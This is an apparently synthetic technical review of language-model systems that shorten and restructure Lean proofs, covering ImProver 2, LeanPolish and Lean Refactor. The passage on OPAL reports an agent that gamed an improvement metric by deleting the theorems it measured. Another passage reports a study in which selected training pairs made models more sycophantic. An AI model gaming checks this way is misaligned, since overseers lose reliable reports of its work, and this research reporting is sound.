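The tactics `simp` and `simp_all` simplify with the facts in brackets and with a long default list, `aesop` runs a general search, and `<;>` applies the next tactic to every goal that remains. The name `cross` refers to a definition, so it does not count as a lemma. Counting by hand gives:

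| Version | Tactics | Lemmas named |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10 | 4 |
| Rewritten for length | 2 | 4 |
| Rewritten for dependencies | 5 | 0 |

Ahuja and colleagues report that the number of named lemmas fell from 2 to 0. Their definition would give a fall from 4 to 0, so their program seems to count by a narrower rule. Under either count, the two preferences led to different proofs, and someone who wants both short proofs and few names has to decide how to trade one for the other.

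### Counting subproofs that do some work

The modularity metric counts claims that a proof introduces for itself, for example with `have`. The goals that appear when a tactic splits the current goal, such as the two directions above, don't count. Three safeguards remove claims that would inflate the score:

- A claim must not repeat an earlier goal or merely repackage the goal it came from. The program compares goals after normalizing them, so renaming a variable doesn't make a claim new.
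- The proof of the claim must have more than two steps, which excludes anything that a single automatic tactic can settle.
- Something must use the claim. The program starts with the claims that the main argument uses, adds the claims used in proving those, and continues until it finds no more. Two useless claims that cite only each other therefore score nothing.

The eight copies of `1 = 1` would score zero, because each has a one-step proof and nothing uses it.

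A test theorem from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, shows what can still get through. KD and KDB are two logical systems, and KDB has one more axiom. The theorem says that KDB proves everything KD proves. The human proof is a single line. It cites a library lemma, `normal_weakerThan_of_subset`, which says that adding axioms never loses a theorem, and leaves the comparison of axioms to `aesop`. It scores 0 for modularity. The rewrite scores 2 and looks like this, in abbreviated notation:

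```
have h₁ : KD.axioms ⊆ KDB.axioms → KD ≤ KDB := by
  intro h
  apply normal_weakerThan_of_subset
  apply h
have h₂ : KD.axioms ⊆ KDB.axioms := by
  ...                       -- checks the axioms case by case
exact h₁ h₂
```

The claim `h₂` may help a reader, since it states the fact the theorem depends on. But `h₁` only repeats the library lemma for these two systems. It passes because its proof has three steps and the last line uses `h₁`. The rule against repackaging might have excluded it, since its conclusion is the theorem itself, but Ahuja and colleagues count it. They also instructed the model in the prompt never to create "artificial or superficial modularity". They acknowledge that the safeguards still admit some debatable subproofs, and `h₁` is a mild case of the fake modularity that Fu and colleagues warn about.

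### Learning from pairs of proofs

Along with each theorem and its proof, the model receives extra context: the statements of the lemmas and definitions that the proof names, the goal at every step, and an explanation of the proof in ordinary language. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The model writes several rewrites of each proof.
2. Lean checks them, and a program calculates how much each one improves the metric.
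3. The program drops theorems that the model already improves too easily and mixes in examples from earlier rounds, which keeps the model's output from becoming too uniform.
4. Rewrites that compile and improve the metric by more than a threshold become winners. All others become losers.
5. The program pairs better winners with worse winners, and winners with losers.
6. The model trains on these pairs.

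Suppose a proof names five lemmas, the threshold is zero, and the model trained for dependencies writes four versions:

| Rewrite | Compiles | Lemmas named | Improvement | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 3 | winner |
| B | yes | 4 | 1 | winner |
| C | yes | 5 | 0 | loser |
| D | no | 0 | none | loser |

The possible pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. These pairs act as a correctness gate because D is never the preferred proof, even though it names no lemmas. But no pair contains both C and D, so the model is never trained to prefer a valid but unchanged proof over a broken one.

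The training loss comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, who used it to improve answers to math problems. Let w be the preferred output in a pair and l the other. Write p(w) for the probability that the model in training assigns to w, and p₀(w) for the probability it assigned when the round began. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β·[ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] ) − α·log p(w) / |w|.

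The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, |w| is the length of w in tokens, and α and β are constants. Pang and colleagues set β to 0.1. The σ term shrinks as w gains probability relative to l. At the start of a round, both logarithms are zero, so the term equals 0.69. If training raises log p(w) by 2 and lowers log p(l) by 3, the difference is 5 and the term falls to 0.47.

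It would also fall to 0.47 if log p(w) dropped by 3 and log p(l) by 8. The model would then be less likely to write either output, including the good one. The formula's last part, the likelihood term, prevents this by penalizing a low probability for w itself. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on grade-school math problems, one round of training brought a model to 73.1 percent correct with this term and 61.8 percent without it. They compared only correct answers with incorrect ones. ImProver 2 adds pairs of two valid outputs, which teach the model that one correct proof is better than another.

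### What the trained models gained

The test theorems come from source files that Ahuja and colleagues kept out of training. For each theorem, they took the best of 16 attempts. The table gives the average number of tactics removed, named lemmas removed and subproofs added per theorem. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the result without the extra context and the second is the result with it.

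| Model | Length | Dependencies | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7B | 0.118 / 0.236 | 0.050 / 0.056 | 0.003 / 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 0.308 / 0.355 | 0.153 / 0.209 | 0.055 / 0.100 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.321 / 0.508 | 0.181 / 0.406 | 0.075 / 0.092 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.660 / 0.875 | 0.208 / 0.315 | 0.120 / 0.183 |
| ImProver 2, 7B, with context | 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.143 |

For length, giving the base model the context produced more than half of the total gain. For modularity and dependencies, nearly all the gain came from training. This is probably because pretraining data contains many shortened proofs but few rewritten to name fewer lemmas.

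Without the context, none of the larger models matched ImProver 2 on modularity, and GPT-5 barely beat it on dependencies. But ImProver 2 had the context, so it is fairer to compare it with the larger models' scores when they had it too, and there GPT-5 wins on all three metrics. Ahuja and colleagues therefore present their result as evidence that a small model can specialize, not that it beats the strongest systems. The larger models also date from 2025. A small model is still attractive to a project that wants to process a whole library on its own machines.

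The averages are small because most proofs did not improve. The model trained for length shortened about 12 percent of them, by 2.7 tactics on average. The gains also varied widely between projects. The average was 1.28 tactics per theorem in HepLean, a physics library, where one proof repeated nearly the same simplification in eight cases and the rewrite combined them. In Mathlib the average was 0.016, about one tactic for every 60 theorems. Bolton Bailey had asked whether ProofOptimizer could shorten Mathlib's proofs. A small model that rewrites each proof in one step appears barely able to do so, because Mathlib's reviewers have already made most of the easy cuts. Mathlib's proofs did improve on the other two metrics, which its reviewers had not been trying to optimize.

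Ahuja and colleagues also tested the model on a few proofs that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. With 64 attempts per proof, the model cut one from 80 tactics to 54, but it removed only 3 of 18 named lemmas from another, an effect they call negligible.

### Fewer valid rewrites and more useful ones

Training for dependencies made the model less reliable. It produced a rewrite that compiled for 75.4 percent of the test theorems before training and 46.4 percent after two rounds, but the share of theorems with a valid and improved proof rose from 3.7 to 10.6 percent. Part of the change may be due to the extra context, which the untrained model did not have in this comparison.

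The way the pairs are built probably contributes to this. A cautious rewrite that compiles but names as many lemmas as the original is the losing member of a pair, just as a failed rewrite is, so training does little to encourage caution. Valid rewrites with no improvement fell from 71.7 percent of theorems to 35.8 percent, and they account for nearly all the valid rewrites that disappeared. The user loses little, since the original proof is still there.

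Training for length avoided the trade-off. The share that compiled rose from 61.7 to 68.2 percent after three rounds, and the share that improved nearly doubled. But after a third round of training on dependencies, the share that compiled fell to 36.8 percent and the share that improved fell to 6.9 percent, so Ahuja and colleagues kept the model from the second round.

They suggest that an agent able to read Lean's error messages and repair its attempts might avoid the trade-off, but they tested only single-step rewriting. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes such an agent. It tests its own proposals, and a separate program keeps the best verified proof so far.

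### Lemmas that a proof uses without naming

As the intersection proofs showed, an automatic tactic can use lemmas that the proof never names. The clearest case among ImProver 2's rewrites is a Mathlib theorem that applies to subgroups, among other things. For subgroups, it says that K is maximal exactly when K is not the whole group and any subgroup containing K and an element outside K is the whole group. The human proof is one `simp_rw` call that names five lemmas. ImProver 2's version names only two of them and finishes with `simp_all` and `tauto`, a tactic for propositional logic.

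The three names that disappeared are `and_comm`, `and_imp` and `exists_imp`, which are rules of pure logic. The last two are on the default list that `simp_all` uses, so the new proof probably still relies on them. It also has four tactics where the original had one, so it scores worse on the length metric.

Having fewer names to remember may help someone writing or maintaining the proof. But a reader learns less about which facts the proof depends on, and a maintainer gets less help finding out why it broke. Ahuja and colleagues ran all their tests on one version of Lean, so the results don't show whether proofs with fewer names break less often after updates.

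A program could find the hidden lemmas, because automatic tactics write their own steps into the proof term (Aryal 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*). A stricter metric could therefore count every lemma in the term, but the count would depend heavily on which tactics the proof's author called. A tactic such as `omega`, for example, writes a long certificate to justify its answer. When Aryal compared human and AI proof terms, he had to collapse each certificate into a single step to separate the author's choices from the steps the tactic generated. He also found that OpenAI's proof terms are longer than Mathlib's mainly because OpenAI's proofs call more automation. So a rewrite that looks shorter on the page can be longer in the form that Lean checks.

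### What maintainers change

Ahuja and colleagues did not ask maintainers which proofs they prefer. They suggest that later work could have a language model score proofs for those preferences, an approach closer to grading by rubric. Mathlib's history offers some indirect evidence. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, examined 27,594 changes made to Mathlib since August 2023 and found that 41 percent were maintenance and added no new mathematics. They sorted this work by keywords into six kinds:

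| Kind of maintenance | Changes |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates and unused code | 2,111 |
| Making names and interfaces consistent | 1,875 |
| Moving or splitting files | 1,373 |
| Shortening proofs | 1,271 |
| Generalizing results | 984 |
| Speeding up compilation | 266 |

Maintainers regularly shorten proofs, so the length metric matches their practice, and they accept automation when they do it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a maintainer replaced a 25-line induction with two lines that use a newer lemma and `grind`. Maintainers therefore don't seem to regard hidden reliance on automation as a fault in itself. Neither naming fewer lemmas nor adding subproofs appears among the six categories. This is only weak evidence against those metrics, because Liu and colleagues chose the categories and a keyword search would miss a goal that people rarely mention.

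There is stronger reason to doubt that machine-written proofs need more subproofs. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four AI-written libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. The AI-written libraries average 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, while the human-written ones average 0.21 to 0.64. No other theorem can use an inline claim, so a person building a library would often make it a separate lemma. ImProver 2's modularity metric rewards inline claims, so a model that maximized it would write proofs even less like Mathlib's. The comparison is imperfect because *Lean Census* counts every `have`, including trivial ones that ImProver 2 would exclude. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs also has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, which suggests that inline claims are more acceptable in a proof that nobody will build on.

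Aryal measured whether such claims shorten proofs. A claim can do so if the proof uses it several times, since the argument for it then appears only once. In his sample, 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib. Proofs in Mathlib use about three quarters of their intermediate claims only once. Stating such a claim saves no space but can make an argument easier to follow, and although a program can check whether the claim is used, it can't determine whether the claim helps a reader.

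Much of the maintenance that Liu and colleagues found is also beyond a tool that rewrites one proof at a time, since 62 percent of it changes several files. They therefore gave whole projects to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to improve. This requires a stronger gate than ImProver 2's, which lets only a theorem's proof change, because an agent with access to every file can improve almost any metric by deleting theorems. Liu and colleagues let the agent change supporting lemmas but required it to preserve the statements of each project's main results. Without this requirement, 48 percent of the apparent improvements failed a later check, most often because the agent had deleted the mathematics that the metric measured. Showing the agent the rules without enforcing them reduced the share to 7 percent.

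## LeanPolish and what models learn from verified edits

ProofOptimizer and ImProver 2 both learn from their own rewrites, keeping only those that Lean accepts. In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) tested whether a model trained this way learns the preference its designers intended. The test used a program that shortens Lean proofs through small edits, without any language model. Because the program follows fixed rules, its preferences are known exactly, and one can check which of them a model learns from the edits.

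### One edit, step by step

LeanPolish mostly works on steps that close a goal, meaning that they finish proving some claim. Another tactic that proves the same claim can replace such a step without affecting the rest of the proof. In a proof of a 1975 Putnam problem, for example, one goal is n = (a² + a)/2 + (b² + b)/2. The original step is `simpa [add_assoc] using h₁`, which simplifies an earlier fact, h₁, until it matches the goal. LeanPolish handles it as follows:

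1. It recovers the goal from the record that Lean keeps while checking the file.
2. It goes through a menu of 15 tactics in a fixed order, skipping any that would not be shorter than the original. The first seven, from `rfl` to `decide`, fail.
3. The eighth, `linarith`, closes the goal, so the search stops.
4. A set of style rules, the specificity filter, allows the replacement.
5. LeanPolish puts `linarith` into the file, and Lean checks the whole file again.

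The program stores the goal, the old step, the new step and the seven failures. It also deletes unused facts and commands that never run. In one proof, about two dozen commands followed a step that had already finished the goal. Bourigault released 33,402 accepted edits and 65,596 failed attempts. About half of the accepted edits are deletions, and nearly all the rest are tactic replacements.

### A filter for maintainable steps

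The specificity filter has no bearing on correctness, since Lean would accept the edits it rejects. It ranks tactics by how specific their method is. For example, `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, may give way only to `rfl`, which proves that two expressions are equal by definition. `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, may not give way to the more general `simp`. A single step in which the author named a lemma or wrote out an argument stays as it is. One edit that breaks this last rule replaces an explicit swap of two facts, in both directions, with a call to automation:

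```
exact ⟨fun ⟨h1, h2⟩ => ⟨h2, h1⟩, fun ⟨h1, h2⟩ => ⟨h2, h1⟩⟩   -- original
tauto                                                       -- shorter
```

Bourigault describes the filter as a preference for maintainable proofs but did not test whether proofs that pass it keep working longer. Lean's documentation gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Terminal vs Non-Terminal Positions*, `simp` is fragile in the middle of a proof because new library lemmas can change the goal it leaves for the next step. A `simp` that closes a goal breaks much less often. LeanPolish's replacements all close goals, so much of the automation the filter excludes would be of this safer kind.

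The last entry on the menu, `simp?`, produces a `simp only` call that lists the lemmas it used, which Mathlib's maintainers would usually reject. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* advise against such lists in closing steps unless the plain `simp` is particularly slow, because a long list hides the important lemmas and can break when a lemma is renamed. Damiano Testa wrote on the Lean community's chat server (Lean Zulip, 2025) that maintainability and performance sometimes conflict. The filter is therefore one reasonable policy among several. When Bourigault switched it off on 500 machine-written files, LeanPolish shortened 180 files instead of 167, but the total saving stayed at 6.58 percent.

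### Two shortcuts in the data

In one of Bourigault's tests, a model had to pick the tactic that works for a given goal from several candidates. After training on about 54,000 pairs, the model was right in all 718 test groups. Random guessing would have been right 22 percent of the time, and an untrained model was right 35 percent of the time.

A rule that ignores the goal and picks whichever candidate comes latest on the menu also gets all 718 groups right. This works because LeanPolish stops at its first success, so each group contains the winning tactic and those it tried earlier. In the Putnam example, these are `linarith` and the seven failures. We therefore can't tell from the perfect score whether the model learned any mathematics or only the order of the menu. Preference pairs that set an accepted edit against a failed one have the same flaw.

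In another test, a model had to write an edit at each of 1,406 steps where LeanPolish had found one. The edit could be a shorter replacement or a marker meaning "delete this". Bourigault trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one specialized in Lean and one in general programming. They produced valid, shorter edits at 77 to 87 percent of the steps, depending on the model and the source of the proofs.

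The right answer was to delete at 558 of the steps, or 40 percent, and each time the prompt contained the words "(no local goal)". A rule that deletes whenever those words appear gets all 558 right without a model. On AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam, this rule alone achieved 90 percent of the Lean-specialized model's saving.

Training taught the models more than this. On tactic replacements alone, the trained models succeeded at 42 to 79 percent of the steps, compared with 0 to 18 percent for untrained models given four examples in the prompt. But they learned to imitate LeanPolish. The Lean-specialized model reproduced its exact edit more than 80 percent of the time, and no trained model found an edit that saved more tokens than LeanPolish's.

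### Recording the whole menu

Bourigault removed the ordering shortcut by making LeanPolish try all 15 tactics and record every result, which increased search time by at most 30 percent. The complete record shows that `omega`, `gcongr` and `tauto` also work in the Putnam example. The best candidate is now the one with the fewest characters that the filter allows. `omega` and `tauto` tie at five characters, and LeanPolish picks `omega` because it comes earlier in the menu.

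The ranking test then became much harder. The table shows how often each method chose the best candidate, or one tied for best, at 2,388 steps where such a candidate existed.

| Method | Best candidate chosen |
|---|---|
| Latest on the menu | 0.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% |
| Best untrained model | 36.9% |
| Trained model without the goal | 51.0% |
| Trained model with the goal | 70.1% |
| LeanPolish's original search, stopping at the first success | 76.9% |

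The rule that had been perfect now never succeeds, probably because the last item on the menu produces a long list of lemma names. The trained model scores 19 points higher when it can see the goal, which is good evidence that it learned something about which tactics suit which goals. It still does worse than the original search, which can test each candidate in Lean.

The preference behind these scores is also rather arbitrary. Replacing `linarith` with `omega` saves three letters but no tokens, and Bourigault found that recording the full menu did not shorten proofs any further.

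### Training compared with more searching

Training should be judged by how much it helps a model shorten a whole proof without being told where the edits are. The natural baseline is to run LeanPolish again, because one edit can make another possible. For instance, a new tactic may make an earlier fact unnecessary, so the next pass can delete it. Running the program repeatedly until nothing changed took four to eight rounds.

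The table gives the percentage of tokens removed. A "rewriter" produces a whole new proof, and an "editor" proposes changes to single steps. All the models in the table are versions of the Lean-specialized one.

| Method | miniF2F, 99 files | PutnamBench, 19 files | AxiomProver, 12 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPolish, one pass | 20.0 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| LeanPolish, repeated | 29.8 | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| Untrained rewriter | 12.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
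| Trained rewriter | 16.4 | 5.5 | |
| One pass, then untrained editor | 23.1 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| One pass, then trained editor | 22.4 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| LeanPolish and trained editor in turn | | 20.3 | 5.1 |

Training clearly helped the rewriter, which nearly doubled its savings on PutnamBench after about an hour on one GPU. It did not measurably help the editor, since an untrained model given four examples did equally well. On miniF2F, repeated search beat every combination of search and a model that Bourigault tried. Part of repeated search's advantage on PutnamBench comes from computing time, because the one-pass run hit its time limits on several files. A single pass that did not hit those limits removed 11.9 percent.

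Models found additional cuts in the harder proofs, where alternating between LeanPolish and the trained editor gave the best results. Bourigault reports no such run with an untrained editor, so the gain may not be due to training. An earlier experiment suggests what a model can contribute. The Lean Zulip thread *David Renshaw* (2025) is about Renshaw's tool tryAtEachStep, which tries one chosen tactic at every step of a proof. With a small language model added, the tool shortened an olympiad proof by applying a hypothesis to well-chosen values instead of splitting into cases. The search tactic `aesop` could not do this alone, and Renshaw guessed that the model was needed to choose the values. A menu of fixed tactics has the same limitation as `aesop`.

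Much larger models have since changed the comparison. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a tool for measuring its attempts in Lean and up to $3 per proof, with no further training. The model cut 60 proofs by about 80 percent on average. A symbolic optimizer then improved the combined score, out of 100, by only 0.07 points. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* reports a similar gain of 0.11 points from sixteen symbolic passes after its model finished. The proofs differ from Bourigault's, so the percentages aren't comparable. But symbolic search looks like a hard baseline for a small model to beat, and a much easier one for a frontier model that can test its own work.

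### How the trained editor broke the filter

On AxiomProver's proofs, the trained and untrained editors saved almost exactly the same number of tokens, but in different ways. Of the untrained editor's 414 edits, 397 deleted redundant lines. The trained editor deleted nothing and replaced tactics, nearly always with tactics from LeanPolish's menu. Of 753 such replacements, 526 violated the specificity filter, typically by replacing an explicit argument with automation. When Bourigault enforced the filter, the saving fell from 3.65 to 2.38 percent.

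This happened even though every tactic replacement in the training data had passed the filter. The trained editor obeyed the filter 96 percent of the time at steps where LeanPolish had found an edit, but only 32 percent of the time at other steps that Bourigault tested. The most likely reason is that the training data contained thousands of examples of shortening a step and none of leaving an explicit one as it was. LeanPolish did not record the edits that its filter rejected or the steps that it left alone. A designer who wants a model to learn when not to edit would probably have to record those cases too.

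### Savings on human and machine-written proofs

LeanPolish removed 0.27 percent of the tokens in a sample of 5,789 human-written files from Mathlib. On Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs, it removed 19.7 percent in one pass and 27.5 percent after repeated passes. The difference is partly because the miniF2F proofs had more places to fix. LeanPolish made about 18 times as many edits per thousand tokens in them as in the Mathlib files.

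Some machine-written proofs contain less padding. The saving was 2.6 percent on Seed-Prover 1.5's Putnam solutions, 1.3 percent on AxiomProver's, and at most 0.5 percent on two of Aristotle's olympiad proofs, close to Mathlib's figure. The samples are small and the problems differ, so Bourigault does not claim that newer provers write tighter proofs.

The 0.27 percent figure for Mathlib measures only what one cautious program could remove, so Mathlib's proofs may not be as short as they could be. The filter protects single steps that name a lemma or supply an argument, so the program can't make any cut that starts from one of those. Aryal notes that more than a third of the proofs from the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's own.

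### When selection acts as a preference

Bourigault writes that the kernel determines which edits are correct, "but the search decides which edits are recorded". In LeanPolish, the order of the menu, the stopping rule, the filter and the measure of length all affect which edits are recorded. Lean's certificates cover none of these, so a model trained on a dataset in which every edit is verified can still learn a habit that nobody intended.

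Work outside mathematics shows that selecting training examples can change a model's behavior even when the examples themselves are unaltered. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores ordinary preference pairs by how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer. Models trained on the highest-scoring pairs became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection.

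ProofOptimizer and ImProver 2 also train on selected search results. Bourigault counts their data as the same general kind, but she did not test either system. The menu-order shortcut can't arise in the same form in these systems, because they sample whole proofs instead of working through a fixed list. The effect of the selection rule should still appear, however, and repeated training could amplify it.

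Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the mathematics. A model generates many outputs, a selector favors those with a higher reward r, and the model retrains on the selection. In the ideal case, one round changes the probability p(x) of an output x to

p′(x) = p(x)·e^r(x) / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the model's current outputs. Suppose that correct proofs are either explicit or automated, and that selecting for brevity gives the automated ones a reward of 1 and the explicit ones 0. Each round then multiplies the odds of an automated proof by e, about 2.7. If 10 percent of proofs are automated at the start, the share rises to 23 percent after one round, 69 percent after three and 94 percent after five. Lean would accept every proof along the way, and nobody would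 have asked for more automation.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model retrains only on its own selected outputs and fits them perfectly, its expected reward eventually reaches the maximum and the variance of the reward vanishes. Mixing in reference data at each round limits the drift. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing at random between two selection rules can also preserve variety if the rules favor sufficiently different outputs. A proof-shortening system could select for brevity in some rounds and for explicit steps in others, though neither paper tested this on proofs.

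LeanPolish provides direct evidence from only one small round of self-training. Bourigault let the trained editor propose changes at 5,472 steps that LeanPolish had left unchanged, and kept the 372 distinct new edits that compiled, 40 percent of which violated the filter. Further training on all 372, mixed with earlier examples, lowered the editor's success on held-out tactic replacements from 74.9 to 72.9 percent. Training only on the edits that obeyed the filter, with deletions excluded, lowered it to 70.7 percent. The model trained on all 372 edits followed the filter about as often as before, at 34 percent of steps outside LeanPolish's own choices, compared with 32 percent. Violations therefore did not become more common, but the extra training amounted to only 10 to 12 updates of the model, too few to show the effect of many rounds.

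## Lean Refactor and proofs that must survive new library versions

Bourigault left open whether proofs that pass LeanPolish's filter survive updates better. In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question by shortening proofs in one version of Lean and compiling the results, unchanged, in ten later versions. Their system also uses measurements of speed and version compatibility to choose the advice a model receives when it rewrites a proof.

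### How an update breaks a correct proof

Lean and Mathlib change almost every week. Besides renaming or removing lemmas, an update can change what a tactic does, which is the danger for the first of these two proofs:

```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : b = 0) : a + b + 0 = a := by
  simp       -- leaves the goal b = 0
  exact h    -- needs the goal in that form

example (a b : ℕ) (h : b = 0) : a + b + 0 = a := by
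  omega      -- closes the goal
```

In the first proof, `simp` drops the zero and then uses a library rule to turn a + b = a into b = 0. If a release removed that rule from `simp`'s default list, `simp` would stop at a + b = a and `exact h` would fail. The second proof is sturdier because no later step depends on the output of `omega`, though it could still fail if a release made `omega` weaker.

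To avoid breakage, projects usually pin the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib they use, which postpones repairs until they upgrade. Language models add to the problem because their training data ends before the latest releases, so they may call lemmas that no longer exist.

### A bank of 9,237 strategies

Lu and colleagues built a database of advice for the model that rewrites proofs, and made it easy to change which advice the model receives. They did not train the model itself.

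Lean Refactor began with theorems from Mathlib and three other collections and used two models to prove those that lacked proofs. A model then shortened every proof of more than 50 tokens and lengthened the rest. This gave over 200,000 pairs, each with a long and a short proof of the same theorem, both accepted by Lean. The model described the changes in each pair as general strategies and marked the lines of the long proof where each strategy applied. Merging duplicates reduced 481,567 descriptions to 9,237 strategies.

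Each strategy has a title, a description, a note on when to use it, instructions, a before-and-after example and a rough estimate of the length it saves. One strategy is for proofs that show two matrices are equal by proving each entry separately. It replaces the separate claims with a command that splits the goal into entries, followed by a single `simp` call for all of them.

Two further annotations come from measurements. The speed annotation is the median cut in compilation time over all the pairs behind a strategy. For the compatibility annotation, Lu and colleagues took the short proofs, written for Lean 4.24, and also compiled them in versions 4.14, 4.16 and 4.22. A strategy counts as compatible with a version only if all its short proofs compile there. This rule is strict, because a strategy with 50 short proofs, each with an independent 99 percent chance of compiling in an old version,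 would pass only about 60 percent of the time. A proof can also fail because of a line unrelated to the strategy.

Lean checked the proofs, but only a language model judged the advice. One of the two strategies printed in the paper contains a mistake. Given a number a for which P(a, y) holds for every y, the goal is to find an x for which P(x, y − k) holds for every y. The recommended choice is x = a + k, but x = a always works and a + k often doesn't. Such mistakes waste some of the model's attempts but can't produce a wrong proof, since Lean rejects rewrites that fail.

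### From the user's objective to a rewritten proof

A search model finds strategies whose "when to use" note resembles a given piece of a proof, and the user's objective determines what happens to the results. Suppose the search finds these three (the figures are invented) and the rewriting model will see two of them:

| Strategy | Similarity | Compilation time | Compatible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
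| Try every value | 0.82 | 40% slower | all four |
| Cite a library lemma | 0.78 | 55% faster | 4.22, 4.24 |
| Merge repeated branches | 0.74 | 20% faster | all four |

For a user who wants the shortest proof, the system returns the two most similar strategies, "try every value" and "cite a library lemma". For a user who wants speed, it ranks the strategies by their effect on compilation time, so "merge repeated branches" replaces "try every value". For a user working in Lean 4.16, it removes "cite a library lemma". Users can also combine the speed and version rules.

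A long proof that two 2×2 matrices are equal would go through the system like this:

1. **Retrieval.** The system cuts the proof into pieces of 5, 10 and 20 lines and searches the bank for each. The piece with the four separate entries matches the matrix strategy.
2. **Planning.** A language model receives the proof, the statements of the lemmas it uses, and the strategies. It lists possible changes, each with a range of lines.
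3. **Rewriting.** The same model carries out the first change, and Lean compiles the result.
4. **Repair.** If one entry still needs some algebra, Lean reports an error. The model gets the message and might add `ring`. It has three attempts at repair before the system moves on to the next change.
5. **Replanning.** If the new proof compiles and is shorter, it replaces the old one, and the model makes a new plan.

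In the experiments, the process stopped after at most 30 calls to the model. The last step applies the same condition for every objective, so the published procedure never keeps a longer proof, even if it is faster. A preference for speed affects only which strategies the model sees.

### Shorter proofs and compilation time

Lu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for most experiments. The table shows the average percentage cut in length. "Random" means the model saw strategies drawn at random from the bank.

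| Benchmark | ProofOptimizer | No strategies | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 87.9 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| PutnamBench | 57.2 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 70.4 |
| Putnam 2025 | | 75.2 | 74.3 | 79.3 |

Lean Refactor does better with retrieved strategies, but not with randomly chosen ones. It also beats ProofOptimizer on PutnamBench without any strategies, so part of its advantage there comes from the planning loop and a stronger model. On proofs from four research projects, mostly long ones, the average cut was between 20 and 34 percent.

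Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and compilation time, because some short tactics do a lot of work. Their appendix gives an example from a school competition. Four natural numbers satisfy

ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146, cd + c + d = 104 and abcd = 8!,

and the task is to prove that a − d = 10. The short proof shows that b is at most 525, tries every value, and runs `simp_all` and `nlinarith` on the cases. The long proof, over 130 lines, adds 1 to both sides of the first three equations, which gives

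(a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, (b + 1)(c + 1) = 147 and (c + 1)(d + 1) = 105.

b + 1 must divide both 525 and 147, so it divides 21. Only b = 6 and b = 20 fit the other equations, and b = 6 gives the wrong product. The long proof compiles more than 20 times as fast and also shows why the answer is correct.

The next table shows the average percentage cut in compilation time when the model was given no strategies, strategies chosen for length, or strategies chosen for speed.

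| Benchmark | No strategies | Chosen for length | Chosen for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 26.6 | −104.0 | 30.2 |
| PutnamBench | 36.3 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Putnam 2025 | 49.5 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The figure of −104 means that the time each proof took rose by an average of 104 percent, yet the same proofs saved an average of 1.46 seconds each. Both can be true because a few quick proofs became much slower. Suppose nine proofs go from 10 seconds to 4 and one goes from 1 second to 20. The average change is a 136 percent increase, although the total falls from 91 seconds to 56. Choosing strategies for speed removed this problem on miniF2F. But it beat giving the model no strategies by only 4 to 11 points, so most of the speedup came from the rewriting itself.

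### Whether shortening made proofs more brittle

For the survival test, Lu and colleagues took proofs that compile in Lean 4.19 and tried compiling them in every release up to 4.29. They compared the original proofs with those shortened by ProofOptimizer and by their own system. For some of these versions, the table shows how many proofs still compiled, out of 194 for miniF2F and 75 for PutnamBench.

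| Lean version | miniF2F: original | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor | PutnamBench: original | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 4.23 | 151 | 170 | 175 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| 4.26 | 141 | 162 | 168 | 58 | 48 | 48 |
| 4.29 | 140 | 161 | 166 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

Shortening proofs made them more likely to compile in later versions on miniF2F, but less likely on PutnamBench. In version 4.29, 86 percent of Lean Refactor's miniF2F proofs still compiled, compared with 72 percent of the originals. On PutnamBench, 57 percent of the shortened proofs still compiled, compared with 69 percent of the originals. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the collection of proofs.

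Nearly all the difference comes from version 4.23. In version 4.22, the three sets were within two proofs of each other on both benchmarks. Version 4.23 then broke 36 of the original miniF2F proofs but only 14 of Lean Refactor's, while on PutnamBench it broke 3 original proofs and 13 shortened ones. From 4.23 to 4.29, original and shortened proofs failed at similar rates. Although the test covers ten releases, its results mostly reflect how two collections of proofs fared in a single update, and another update could easily have a different effect.

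Shortening a proof removes steps that could fail, but it may make the remaining steps more likely to fail, so it could raise or lower the proof's chance of surviving an update. In a simple model, a proof survives only if all its steps do. Twenty plain steps, each with a 99 percent chance of surviving, all survive 82 percent of the time. If two calls to heavy automation replace them, the proof survives 90 percent of the time when each call has a 95 percent chance, but only 81 percent of the time when each has a 90 percent chance.

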